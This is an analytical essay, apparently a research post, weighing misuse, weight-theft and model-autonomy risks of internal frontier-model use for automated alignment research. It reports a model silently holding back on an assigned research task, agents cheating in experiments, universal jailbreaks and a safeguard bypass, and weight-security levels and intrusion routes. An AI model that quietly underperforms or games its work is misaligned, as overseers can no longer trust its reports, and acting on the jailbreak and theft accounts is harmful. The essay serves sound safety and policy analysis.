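The strict rule could still be right, because the dates don't show how likely it is that someone would misuse Opus 4.6 inside Anthropic or steal it. If using such a model for research created a large enough chance of a mass-casualty attack, giving up automated alignment research might be justified. But supporters of the rule have to defend losing all of that research, not just a few months of it. And a rule that stopped only alignment research would create the imbalance Carlsmith warned about, with AI speeding up development but not safety.

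Up to August 2026, a ban would have prevented fairly little finished safety work, since the April method failed on Sonnet 4 and most of the August fixes were for small models. It would also have delayed some practical lessons, such as how agents cheat and which controls catch them. Most of the loss would come later, when better agents could do more.

A rule based on autonomy would have left more room. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and none thought it could with the tools available then or soon. OpenAI similarly rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in biology and cyber, but not in the ability to improve AI. So for some months at least, models were past the misuse thresholds, useful for alignment research and still below the autonomy thresholds. The margin may have been small, because some of the Anthropic employees thought Opus 4.6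 could already do the job with powerful enough supporting software.

### Could weaker models do enough?

A supporter of the strict rule can reply that developers should use models below the threshold for alignment research. In May 2025 Anthropic had a fairly capable one, Sonnet 4, so it could have continued automated research under the rule, though with a weaker model.

There is some support for this. Anthropic (2026) had judged that Opus 4.8, the agent in the August study, was no more advanced than its Claude Mythos Preview model, so useful research does not seem to require a developer's best model. Agents with poor judgement may also make up for it by running many cheap experiments, which Anthropic suggests could let them stumble on findings that a more gifted researcher would have reached directly. If Sonnet 4 had needed ten times as many hours as Opus 4.6 at the same hourly cost, the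 April experiment would have cost $180,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

But adding more copies has limits. The April agents converged on similar ideas unless people gave them different directions to explore, and a thousand agents trying the same thing are not much better than ten. Wen and colleagues compared agents that chose their own next step with a simpler search that kept and altered whichever ideas scored best. They attributed the agents' advantage to their ability to read the logs of a failed experiment, work out what had gone wrong and fix it. They expect this advantage to grow as models get better at planning and analysis. Weaker models would be worse at diagnosing and fixing failed experiments.

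Sonnet 5's success in training a stronger model gives the reply only limited support, because the two models were very close: Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general capability index and Opus 4.8 scored 158. Sonnet 5 is also probably above the threshold, since Anthropic had already put the earlier Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3. Once mid-range models had crossed the threshold too, a laboratory following the strict rule would have had to rely on older or smaller ones.

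The rule would also affect checking. In the August study, Opus 4.8 reviewed the agents' code and confirmed suspected cheating, while Sonnet 4.6 ran and scored the Petri audits. If the rule covered this work, weaker models would have to supervise the weaker researchers, or people would have to do much more of the checking themselves. If the rule exempted checking, the laboratory would still be running the more dangerous models internally.

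Repeating the April experiment with Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4.6 would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but neither Anthropic study did this.

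## Why might misuse capability matter less inside a laboratory?

A rule that bars a laboratory from using any model past a misuse threshold treats an employee running alignment experiments much like an anonymous customer. The case against the rule is that the two are very different. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Misuse requires a person who wants to cause harm and can get the model's help.
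2. Releasing a model to the public gives some such people access to it.
3. Internal use gives access to only a few people, whom the developer knows and can monitor.
4. Alignment research seldom requires a model to produce anything that would help an attacker.
5. Crossing a misuse threshold is therefore a reason against releasing a model, but not against using it for alignment research inside the laboratory.

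Misuse requires a malicious person, almost by definition. Harm that a model causes on its own is a separate danger, and OpenAI notes that for a model like Astra, this danger applies to internal development as well as release.

Whether the people with internal access are few, known and monitored depends on the company and on who counts as staff. Contractors, for example, held 133 million chats with Anthropic's models while the biological filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

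Most of the automated research that companies have described does not require harmful outputs. An agent that writes training code, reads the logs of a failed run or designs a test for flattery does not need to discuss pathogens. The exceptions are mostly in research on safeguards, where somebody has to make dangerous requests to test whether the model refuses them. Measuring dangerous abilities can also require harmful outputs, and for the biology tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff used a helpful-only version of the model where necessary. A laboratory could reserve such versions for a small team and leave the filters on for everyone else.

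Leaving the filters on would disrupt some alignment work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry cautiously and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Three weeks later it added another filter, which it acknowledges flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Coding and debugging make up much of an automated researcher's work, so the filters could disrupt alignment work more than that average suggests.

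Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises cover only people the developer has chosen to give access to, which leaves out thieves and the model's own actions. Internal misuse could also be much less likely than public misuse and still be too likely to accept. Deciding whether it is acceptable requires at least a rough estimate of how large the internal risk is.

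### A rough model of the two risks

The risk from public misuse is about

*users × share who are malicious × uplift × chance that safeguards fail × harm.*

Harm here is the damage from one successful attack. The risk from internal use is a sum:

*staff misuse + theft + the model's own actions.*

Staff misuse has the same five factors as public misuse, with staff in place of users. The theft term is the chance that somebody steals the weights, multiplied by the harm people would then do with a copy that has no safeguards. The last term is the chance that the model causes a catastrophe by itself, multiplied by the size of the catastrophe.

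An example shows how the terms compare. All the numbers are illustrative, and none is an estimate for a real model. Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom one in a million wants to carry out a mass-casualty attack, which makes 100 people. The model raises each one's yearly chance of success by one in a thousand if the safeguards fail, they fail 10% of the time, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected toll from public misuse is then 100 deaths a year:

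*100,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 100.*

Now suppose that 2,000 staff have access, that malicious people are as rare among them as among the public, and that the internal version has no safeguards whatever:

*2,000 × 0.000001 × 0.001 × 1 × 10,000 = 0.02.*

Staff misuse has an expected death toll 5,000 times smaller than public misuse, even though nothing stops a malicious employee. A leading AI company may attract spies and people with grievances, but if malicious people were a hundred times as common among staff as among customers, the expected toll would rise to 2 deaths a year, a fiftieth of the public figure.

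Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody steals the weights and that the copy reaches the same 100 malicious people. Without safeguards, they would cause 1,000 expected deaths, so the theft term is 10 expected deaths per year. Suppose also that each year there is a one in 100,000 chance that the model's own actions cause a disaster that kills 500,000 people. That term is 5 expected deaths per year.

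In this example, the total internal risk is about 15 expected deaths a year, nearly all of it from theft and the model's own actions. The argument's premises cover only staff misuse, the smallest of the three risks. Someone who accepts every premise could still think internal research too dangerous because of the other two.

Releasing the model would not remove any of the internal terms either. A company that sells access to a model still has staff, stores the weights and runs the model for its own work. In the example, release would raise the total from 15 to 115.

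### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The factors aren't independent, although multiplying them assumes they are. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using those results directly in the formula would cut the chance that safeguards fail from 0.41 to 0.085. But an attacker can try again after a refusal, and can share a trick that works reliably. The safeguards then fail for everyone who has the trick, and the public toll in the example rises from 100 towards 1,000. The figure for staff misuse doesn't change, because the example already assumed no internal safeguards.

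Uplift also depends on what a person already knows. In an Anthropic trial, people with biology PhDs used Mythos Preview to help draw up catastrophic scenarios, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Leading experts could consistently construct largely feasible plans, and Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. An AI company employs many software engineers and probably few virologists, so the uplift for a typical malicious employee may be smaller than average for a biological attack and larger than average for a cyberattack.

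The number of users matters most for harms that many people would commit if they could. Cybercrime is profitable, so probably far more than one in a million members of the public would misuse a skilled hacking model, and keeping it inside the laboratory prevents a great deal of harm. But one capable and determined person is enough to cause a pandemic. Restricting access still helps in that case, but how much depends heavily on whether any of the few remaining users is such a person.

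### How much would stopping the research remove?

Whether a ban on internal research is worthwhile depends on how much of the internal risk it would remove, not just on how large that risk is. This means estimating how much each of the three terms would fall if the research stopped.

Suppose the laboratory in the example stops using the model for alignment research but keeps using it to write product code. Access ends for 200 of the 2,000 staff. Theft becomes 5% less likely because fewer systems hold a copy. The risk from the model's own actions falls by a quarter, the share that came from alignment agents.

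| Source of risk | Expected deaths a year before the ban | Removed by the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Staff misuse | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Theft | 10 | 0.5 |
| The model's own actions | 5 | 1.25 |
| Total | about 15 | about 1.75 |

The ban removes about 12% of the internal risk. It would also prevent any safety improvements the research might have brought to the next model, which the table doesn't include.

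The answer depends heavily on what the laboratory does with the model afterwards. If it deletes every copy, all three terms go to zero, and a laboratory that had kept the model only for research might well do that once the research stopped. The quarter assigned to alignment agents could also be too low, since an agent that works on training the next model has unusual opportunities to do damage. The next three sections review the evidence on theft, insiders and models acting alone, in that order, to determine which of these versions is closest to the truth.

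### Mythos Preview, used inside and withheld outside

Anthropic has used a model internally while withholding it from the public because people might misuse it. Its staff got access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of the model's cyber skills. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

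Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, confirmed that the skills were unusual. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested whether it could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

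Anthropic continued to use the model internally and reported heavy use for coding, generating data and agentic tasks. Before opening it to staff generally, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage internal systems, so it addressed the model's own actions rather than misuse by staff. Anthropic later judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

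This is close to what the argument recommends, but Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. The policy does have thresholds for biology, but Anthropic judged that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even with a general release. The case therefore shows a company making its own judgment about misuse and treating public and internal access differently. It doesn't show that the internal risk was acceptable, a claim that rests on Anthropic's own assessment.

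### Model 2, which Anthropic kept for itself

Anthropic disclosed another internal model in its August 2026 Risk Report, calling it only "Model 2". The company had no plans to release the model, and its staff were using it heavily for the same kinds of work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic described the model as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. It was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. The research score matters more here because automated alignment research needs models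 that can stand in well for researchers.

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never intends to release. Thezvi suggests that the model might be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors, but these are guesses. Model 2 is good evidence that a laboratory can get research value from a model without selling it, but weak evidence that Anthropic withheld it from the public because of misuse risk, as it did with Mythos Preview.

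The same Risk Report raised Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The model's own actions were therefore a growing part of the internal risk, and allowing only staff to use the model does little to prevent those actions.

### Does misuse capability rule out release?

The argument treats crossing a misuse threshold as a reason against release, but dangerous models do not always stay inside the laboratory. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks and could complete the 32-step network attack. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) rated it about level with Mythos Preview, or slightly behind,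 at carrying out a whole attack.

OpenAI relied on controlling what each user could do with the model. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access, the most permissive of which began as a limited preview in May. In one example, a user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in web software. The default model refuses and offers help with detecting the flaw. The version for vetted defenders writes the attack for use in an authorised test environment, but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for specialists OpenAI has checked more closely, will also run the attack against a live system.

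In terms of the formula, Anthropic had cut the number of users, while OpenAI kept the number high and tried to cut the chance that safeguards fail. How far OpenAI succeeded is uncertain. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak, but AISI could not properly verify that version. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe. The episode shows what a leading company was willing to release, but not whether the release was wise.

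Anthropic took a similar approach on 9 June, when it released Fable 5, nine weeks after announcing that Mythos Preview would stay restricted. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, though Anthropic reported that AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. In September, OpenAI cleared Astra for release despite its Critical rating. In all these cases, the dangerous capability delayed release and added conditions, but did not lead to a permanent ban on public use.

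The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that crossing a misuse threshold is a reason against release until the safeguards are good enough. This helps the case for internal research, because a company whose safeguards are good enough for millions of strangers can give its alignment researchers the same protected version with almost no added risk of misuse. Barring those researchers while customers still use the model would be hard to defend on misuse grounds. The difficult cases are models that are not yet safe to release and helpful-only versions, which will never be safe to release.

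### When a public misuse concern reached the staff

The US government has at least once restricted model access for customers and staff together. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the cause to be a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for all customers.

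The report came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same code, so the uplift from the bypass was close to zero. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

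For those 18 days, the order barred some of Anthropic's employees from its best released models because of a weakness in safeguards meant for the public. Employees lost access because of their nationality, regardless of their role or any monitoring of their work. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so foreign researchers could fall back on Opus 4.8. But it took effect the day it arrived, and a laboratory that builds its alignment programme around a single frontier model could lose part of its team just as suddenly.

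## Does the risk of stolen weights defeat the argument?

In the illustrative laboratory, theft of the weights accounted for 10 of the roughly 15 expected deaths a year from keeping a model for internal use. The case for internal research assumes that only a few people, all known to the developer, can use the model. Theft can make that assumption false even if the company never releases the model.

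A stolen copy comes without the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring. It keeps its trained refusals, which are part of the weights, but the thief can remove them with further training. The research organisation RAND (2024) found that to use a stolen model without restrictions, a thief needs only the weights, enough computing power to run the model, and a description of its architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

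A theft is also permanent, because a company can't recall a copied file the way it can close a customer's account in minutes. RAND, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's scale ranks a developer's security by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, summarises the resources each kind of attacker might have.

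| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 professionals |
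| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff, and warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. SL2 mostly means applying standard good practice everywhere. At SL3, the developer cuts the number of people with access to the weights and makes them work through software that lets them use the weights without copying them. At SL4, the developer builds critical protections into hardware. At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is in production.

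In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The size of the weights helps the defender. Dean estimates that a thief would have to move about two terabytes in a month, an average of 0.8 megabytes a second. Many home internet connections are faster than that, so a data centre's ordinary connections would do little to slow the theft. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at a tenth of Dean's rate, the theft takes ten months, which gives the security team much longer to notice it. Some of RAND's experts considered such caps cheap and very useful, while others thought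 they would fail to stop thieves and would get in the way of legitimate work.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

Laboratories do not publish where they fall on this scale, as the speaker noted in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI about protecting weights. The available estimates come from one company's description of its own defences and from outside analysts.

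Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a security programme that aims to protect the company's ASL-3 models against most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups and corporate spies. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and the network limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Anthropic excludes three kinds of attacker from this goal: state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

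On RAND's scale, that falls a little short of SL3, which covers insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay from the spring of 2026, rates the leading companies slightly higher, at broadly SL3. It notes that Anthropic has also adopted some measures that RAND reserves for SL4, such as the ban on unapproved software.

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the leading American companies would stay at level 2 until 2026 and then reach level 3. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at those companies could interact with model weights in their daily research. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney consider the industry's security probably insufficient against states, though they do not assign it a level.

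All of these estimates put the laboratories below SL4. For a model that has crossed only CB-1, SL3 roughly matches the threat, because the people who would gain most are novices and small groups. For a model past CB-2, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 across the industry, and the leading companies would be about one level short.

Even a laboratory that has reached a level can lose its weights. Dean defines each level as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching attacker to steal the weights in under two months. If ten such attackers tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

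*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.*

AI is also making attackers stronger. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. RAND defined its categories of attacker in 2024, before a group with a modest budget could rent AI agents to search for flaws. The measures RAND listed for SL3 may no longer stop a million-dollar attack.

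### What intruders reached in 2026

In October, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, reported that the agents got in through business software made by other companies. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article that relays the Washington Post's reporting, states that the researchers reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. According to Anthropic, they also reached some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, AI system code or model weights.

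Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that staff closed off the access the same day. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

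The intrusion is good evidence that Anthropic's office systems were easier to enter than its own software. It is weaker evidence that the weights were safe, because Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. A hostile group would have had strong reason to continue, perhaps using the pay records and private messages to deceive or pressure someone with access to the weights.

OpenAI had a similar intrusion in September. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that outside researchers used Claude Opus 5 to exploit a flaw in a forum, which they combined with a weakness in OpenAI's login system. They reached the company's GitHub code repository, according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). One company's model helped people break into another, so releasing a model with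 strong hacking skills can raise the risk of theft at every other laboratory.

Organisations that test models are targets too. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In one of them, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that a programming error had silently disabled. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model over the internet. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits on public models. METR did not notice sooner because its tests often use huge amounts of computing and the developer had supplied the credits free, without a spending limit.

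The second incident began in early May, when METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some outputs from non-public models. The attackers probed it in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

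The March attacker stole a key, which is much less dangerous than stolen weights. The key worked only for models the public could already use, and METR could revoke it. METR also holds keys to non-public models and to models without safeguards, but it keeps these behind stricter barriers and believes the attacker did not reach them. Stealing one of those keys would be far more serious, though the developer could still cut off the thief. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release.

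These cases show how outsiders get into systems around the models, but not how often states succeed. RAND warns that most advanced operations continue for years before anyone discovers them, and that many never become public. The lack of any known theft of weights from Anthropic or OpenAI is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### What stopping the research would remove

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, contrasts using a model with training it, which is harder to reverse. A company can remove the risk from customers' use by taking the model offline, and the risk from its own use by stopping that use. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, even if nobody runs the model again.

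A ban on internal research therefore removes only the theft risk that the research adds. Research may put copies on more machines, and it gives more people and programs credentials that an attacker could steal. RAND treats a less secure copy as a separate route to the weights, since an attacker who steals it can bypass strong protection everywhere else. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, and expected developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres. A laboratory that still allows weights on laptops could greatly reduce the risk of theft by ending that practice while continuing the research.

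How much an experiment exposes a model's weights depends on whether it needs the weights or only the model's answers. In Anthropic's April experiment, the Opus 4.6 agents trained models with no more than four billion parameters. They could do that by sending requests to a central server, so the work didn't require putting Opus 4.6 on any extra machines. Other alignment work needs the weights of a powerful model. When Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, Anthropic had to train copies of that more capable model to see whether the data worked.

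How much internal research adds to the risk of theft also depends on the model's other uses. Anthropic's February inventory lists Opus 4.6 as available through three outside cloud platforms and the company's own service. Internal research probably adds little to the exposure from serving the model commercially. An internal-only model has no commercial exposure, so any risk from its use comes from the company's own work. Stopping internal research would therefore remove a larger share of the theft risk for a withheld model than for a released one, especially if coding and other internal uses stopped too.

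The earlier numerical example can show how a ban compares with other options. In that example, the yearly chance of theft was 1%, a theft would cause 1,000 expected deaths, and alignment research accounted for 5% of that chance. Suppose also, again for illustration, that unused weights would still have a 0.4% yearly chance of being stolen, and that better security would take three months to install and then cut the chance to 0.2% a year, even with the model in use.

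| Option | Chance of theft in the first year | Expected deaths, first year | Expected deaths, each later year | Months of research in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1% | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Stop alignment research only | 0.95% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Stop all use but keep the weights | 0.4% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Delete every copy | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise security while using the model | 0.4% | 4 | 2 | 12 |
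| Stop all use until security improves | 0.25% | 2.5 | 2 | 9 |

Stopping alignment research alone barely reduces the risk of theft and loses the whole year's research. Stopping all use reduces the risk much more, but in the first year it works no better than raising security while work continues, and from the second year it works less well. With these numbers, a three-month pause in all use while the company improves its security loses a quarter of the year's research and brings the first-year risk close to the lower long-term level.

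The ranking depends on how much the new security reduces the chance of theft. Stopping all use cuts that chance by 60%, so better security has to cut it by more to do better in the long run. That may be realistic against criminals who break in through neglected software. Against a state prepared to spend $1 billion, an upgrade a company can complete in three months might achieve very little, and deletion would be the only option that reliably removed the risk.

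But deletion does not remove everything worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and someone can pass on part of it in a brief conversation. Dean estimates that about one kilobyte of text could hold valuable secrets. The Slack conversations that Cathedral reached could have contained some of these secrets, even though it did not come close to reaching the weights. A thief with only this knowledge would still have to train a model, which takes time and a lot of computing power.

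### How much harm a thief could do

The example also assumed that a stolen copy would reach all 100 malicious people in the population, which is plausible only if the thief publishes it or sells it widely.

A thief who keeps the model needs computers to run it. RAND put the cost of running a 2024 frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. At that price, ten million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, would cost less than $50. That figure is for a model running on efficient commercial equipment, and a small group would have to rent or buy hardware that can hold a file measured in terabytes. The cost might deter an individual, but it would not stop a well-funded group seeking advice on one biological attack. It would matter much more to someone hoping to run thousands of hacking agents at once.

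The harm from theft also depends on how soon similar models become freely available. Once a developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, the stolen copy no longer gives its holder an advantage. If this happened six months after the theft, the stolen copy would account for only about half of the harm that the example assigns to a full year. The public would still be in danger, but from the open model instead of the stolen one, so an especially burdensome security measure may be worth keeping for only a limited time.

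Who steals the weights probably matters most. A terrorist group with little scientific expertise might gain a lot from a model past CB-1, but SL3 should usually stop such groups. A capable state is much more likely to succeed. It already employs biologists and hackers, so it has less need of a model's help with known weapons, and it would probably want to keep a valuable stolen model to itself. If four fifths of the thefts in the example were by states that kept the copy secret, expected deaths from wider misuse would fall from 10 a year to 2.

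That lower figure leaves out whatever the state does with the model. The state could use it in large cyber operations or to develop a new kind of weapon, and its copy could leak later. The model could also speed up the state's AI research, which would harm the rest of the world in ways that a count of deaths from biological attacks does not include.

### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional account of how AI might develop, includes such a theft. In Dean's supplement, OpenBrain, the leading American company, has an advanced internal model called Agent-2, and China steals its weights in early 2027. OpenBrain responds by raising its security to level 4. The US government learns of the theft within a month and helps the company raise it further. Even with a top-priority government effort, moving from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months.

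The theft in this scenario is not evidence that a real one will happen. Dean based parts of the forecast on anonymous polls of professionals at AI security workshops. Respondents strongly agreed that a state was likely to steal a frontier American model before 2030, which Dean takes as a sign that current security is far from adequate against states. Such polls can show what specialists worry about, but workshop attendees may be more concerned than others in their field.

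In the scenario, OpenBrain uses its models mainly to speed up AI research, and China wants the weights for the same reason. If a ban had stopped only the company's alignment research, Agent-2 would still have been on its servers, working on the next generation of models, and China would have had the same reason to steal it. The company would also have done less safety research by the time the race became closer.

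### A condition on training and storage

Weights can be stolen for as long as they exist, so precautions need to begin before training produces a dangerous model. METR recommends that developers forecast their models' capabilities, avoid training models that their safeguards cannot handle, and secure existing weights before developing more powerful ones. OpenAI's framework already requires some of this. Any model that has reached its Critical threshold, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, needs additional safety and security controls during development, even if OpenAI never releases it.

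A rule built on this reasoning would require a developer to reach a specified level of security before it trains or stores a model likely to cross a misuse threshold. The rule would apply to every copy, including versions that staff make for experiments. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that developers may never test some of these versions for dangerous capabilities because they do not plan to release them. The versions it lists include several that alignment researchers use, such as helpful-only models and models deliberately trained to misbehave. The essay recommends security close to SL4 or better for any internal model more dangerous than the company's best public one.

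If a developer falls short of the required level of security, it should stop all use of the model while it fixes the problem, or delete the weights if it can't. Alignment research would stop too, but could resume as soon as security was good enough. Experiments that need only the model's answers could resume first, because a central server can provide those without making new copies of the weights.

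The chosen security level determines whether the rule leaves any window. SL3 seems a reasonable minimum for a model past CB-1, and the leading laboratories are probably near it. SL4 would suit CB-2 better, though RAND expects it to reduce productivity and convenience considerably more. If Dean's estimate is right, requiring SL5 immediately would amount to a ban for at least most of a year. The technical requirements are also still being developed, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first revision.

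Some people will conclude that no private company can stop a determined government from stealing such a model, and that the consequences of a theft would be intolerable. That is a serious argument against training the model, and for deleting it if it already exists. It is a much weaker argument for a rule that stops the alignment research but leaves the weights in the data centre, where they could still be stolen.

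## How much misuse risk comes from people with inside access?

The case for internal research assumes that few people use an unreleased model, and that the developer knows who they are and monitors what they do. In the illustrative laboratory, 2,000 employees had access, and their misuse accounted for only 0.02 expected deaths a year. That figure could be far too low if more people have access, or if the developer knows less about them, than assumed.

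### Who has access

Several groups can use models that the public cannot, or can use public models with weaker safeguards:

- Researchers and engineers work with unreleased models every day, and some of them also handle the weights.
- Other employees use the same models for coding and routine tasks.
- Contractors rate a model's answers and hold test conversations with it, which the developer uses in training.
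- Outside testers such as METR and AISI examine models before and after release, sometimes with the safeguards removed.
- Partners and approved customers get special access, as the organisations that maintain important software did with Mythos Preview.

AI agents are users too, and an agent often has the permissions of the person who started it.

Outsiders have few ways to check how large these groups are. The Californian, New York and European rules all require developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The guide proposes a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model, but the indicators of insider threat would go mainly to regulators, in confidence. The public therefore learns about insiders mostly from companies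 that choose to disclose their own failures.

### Why some users need fewer safeguards

Testers remove safeguards to learn what an attacker could do after getting past them, as AISI did with Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. Some customers also have legitimate work that the biological filters would block. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company vets these customers by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. Much then depends on how carefully the organisation chooses its own staff.

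Alignment researchers have a further reason to use a helpful-only model, because other models may hold back on safety work that resembles harm. In one experiment, Anthropic wanted Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would misalign a model. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and the researchers discovered this only three days later, when they read its notebook. Thezvi thinks the reluctance was reasonable, since the task was to find new ways to corrupt a model, but agrees that holding back silently could become dangerous. An automated researcher that did so could lead people to conclude that no new methods exist.

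Attackers would value the same access. Anthropic once ran a public challenge to get past an earlier version of its filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four answered all eight, and they took an average of about 50 hours each. Averaged over the eight questions, a helpful-only model's answers scored about 45% higher than theirs on the graders' checklist of details. That comparison probably exaggerates how much a jailbreak weakens a model, because contestants tended to move on once an answer passed. Even so, someone with authorised access to a helpful-only model gets more detailed answers without spending the 50 hours.

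### The contractor gap

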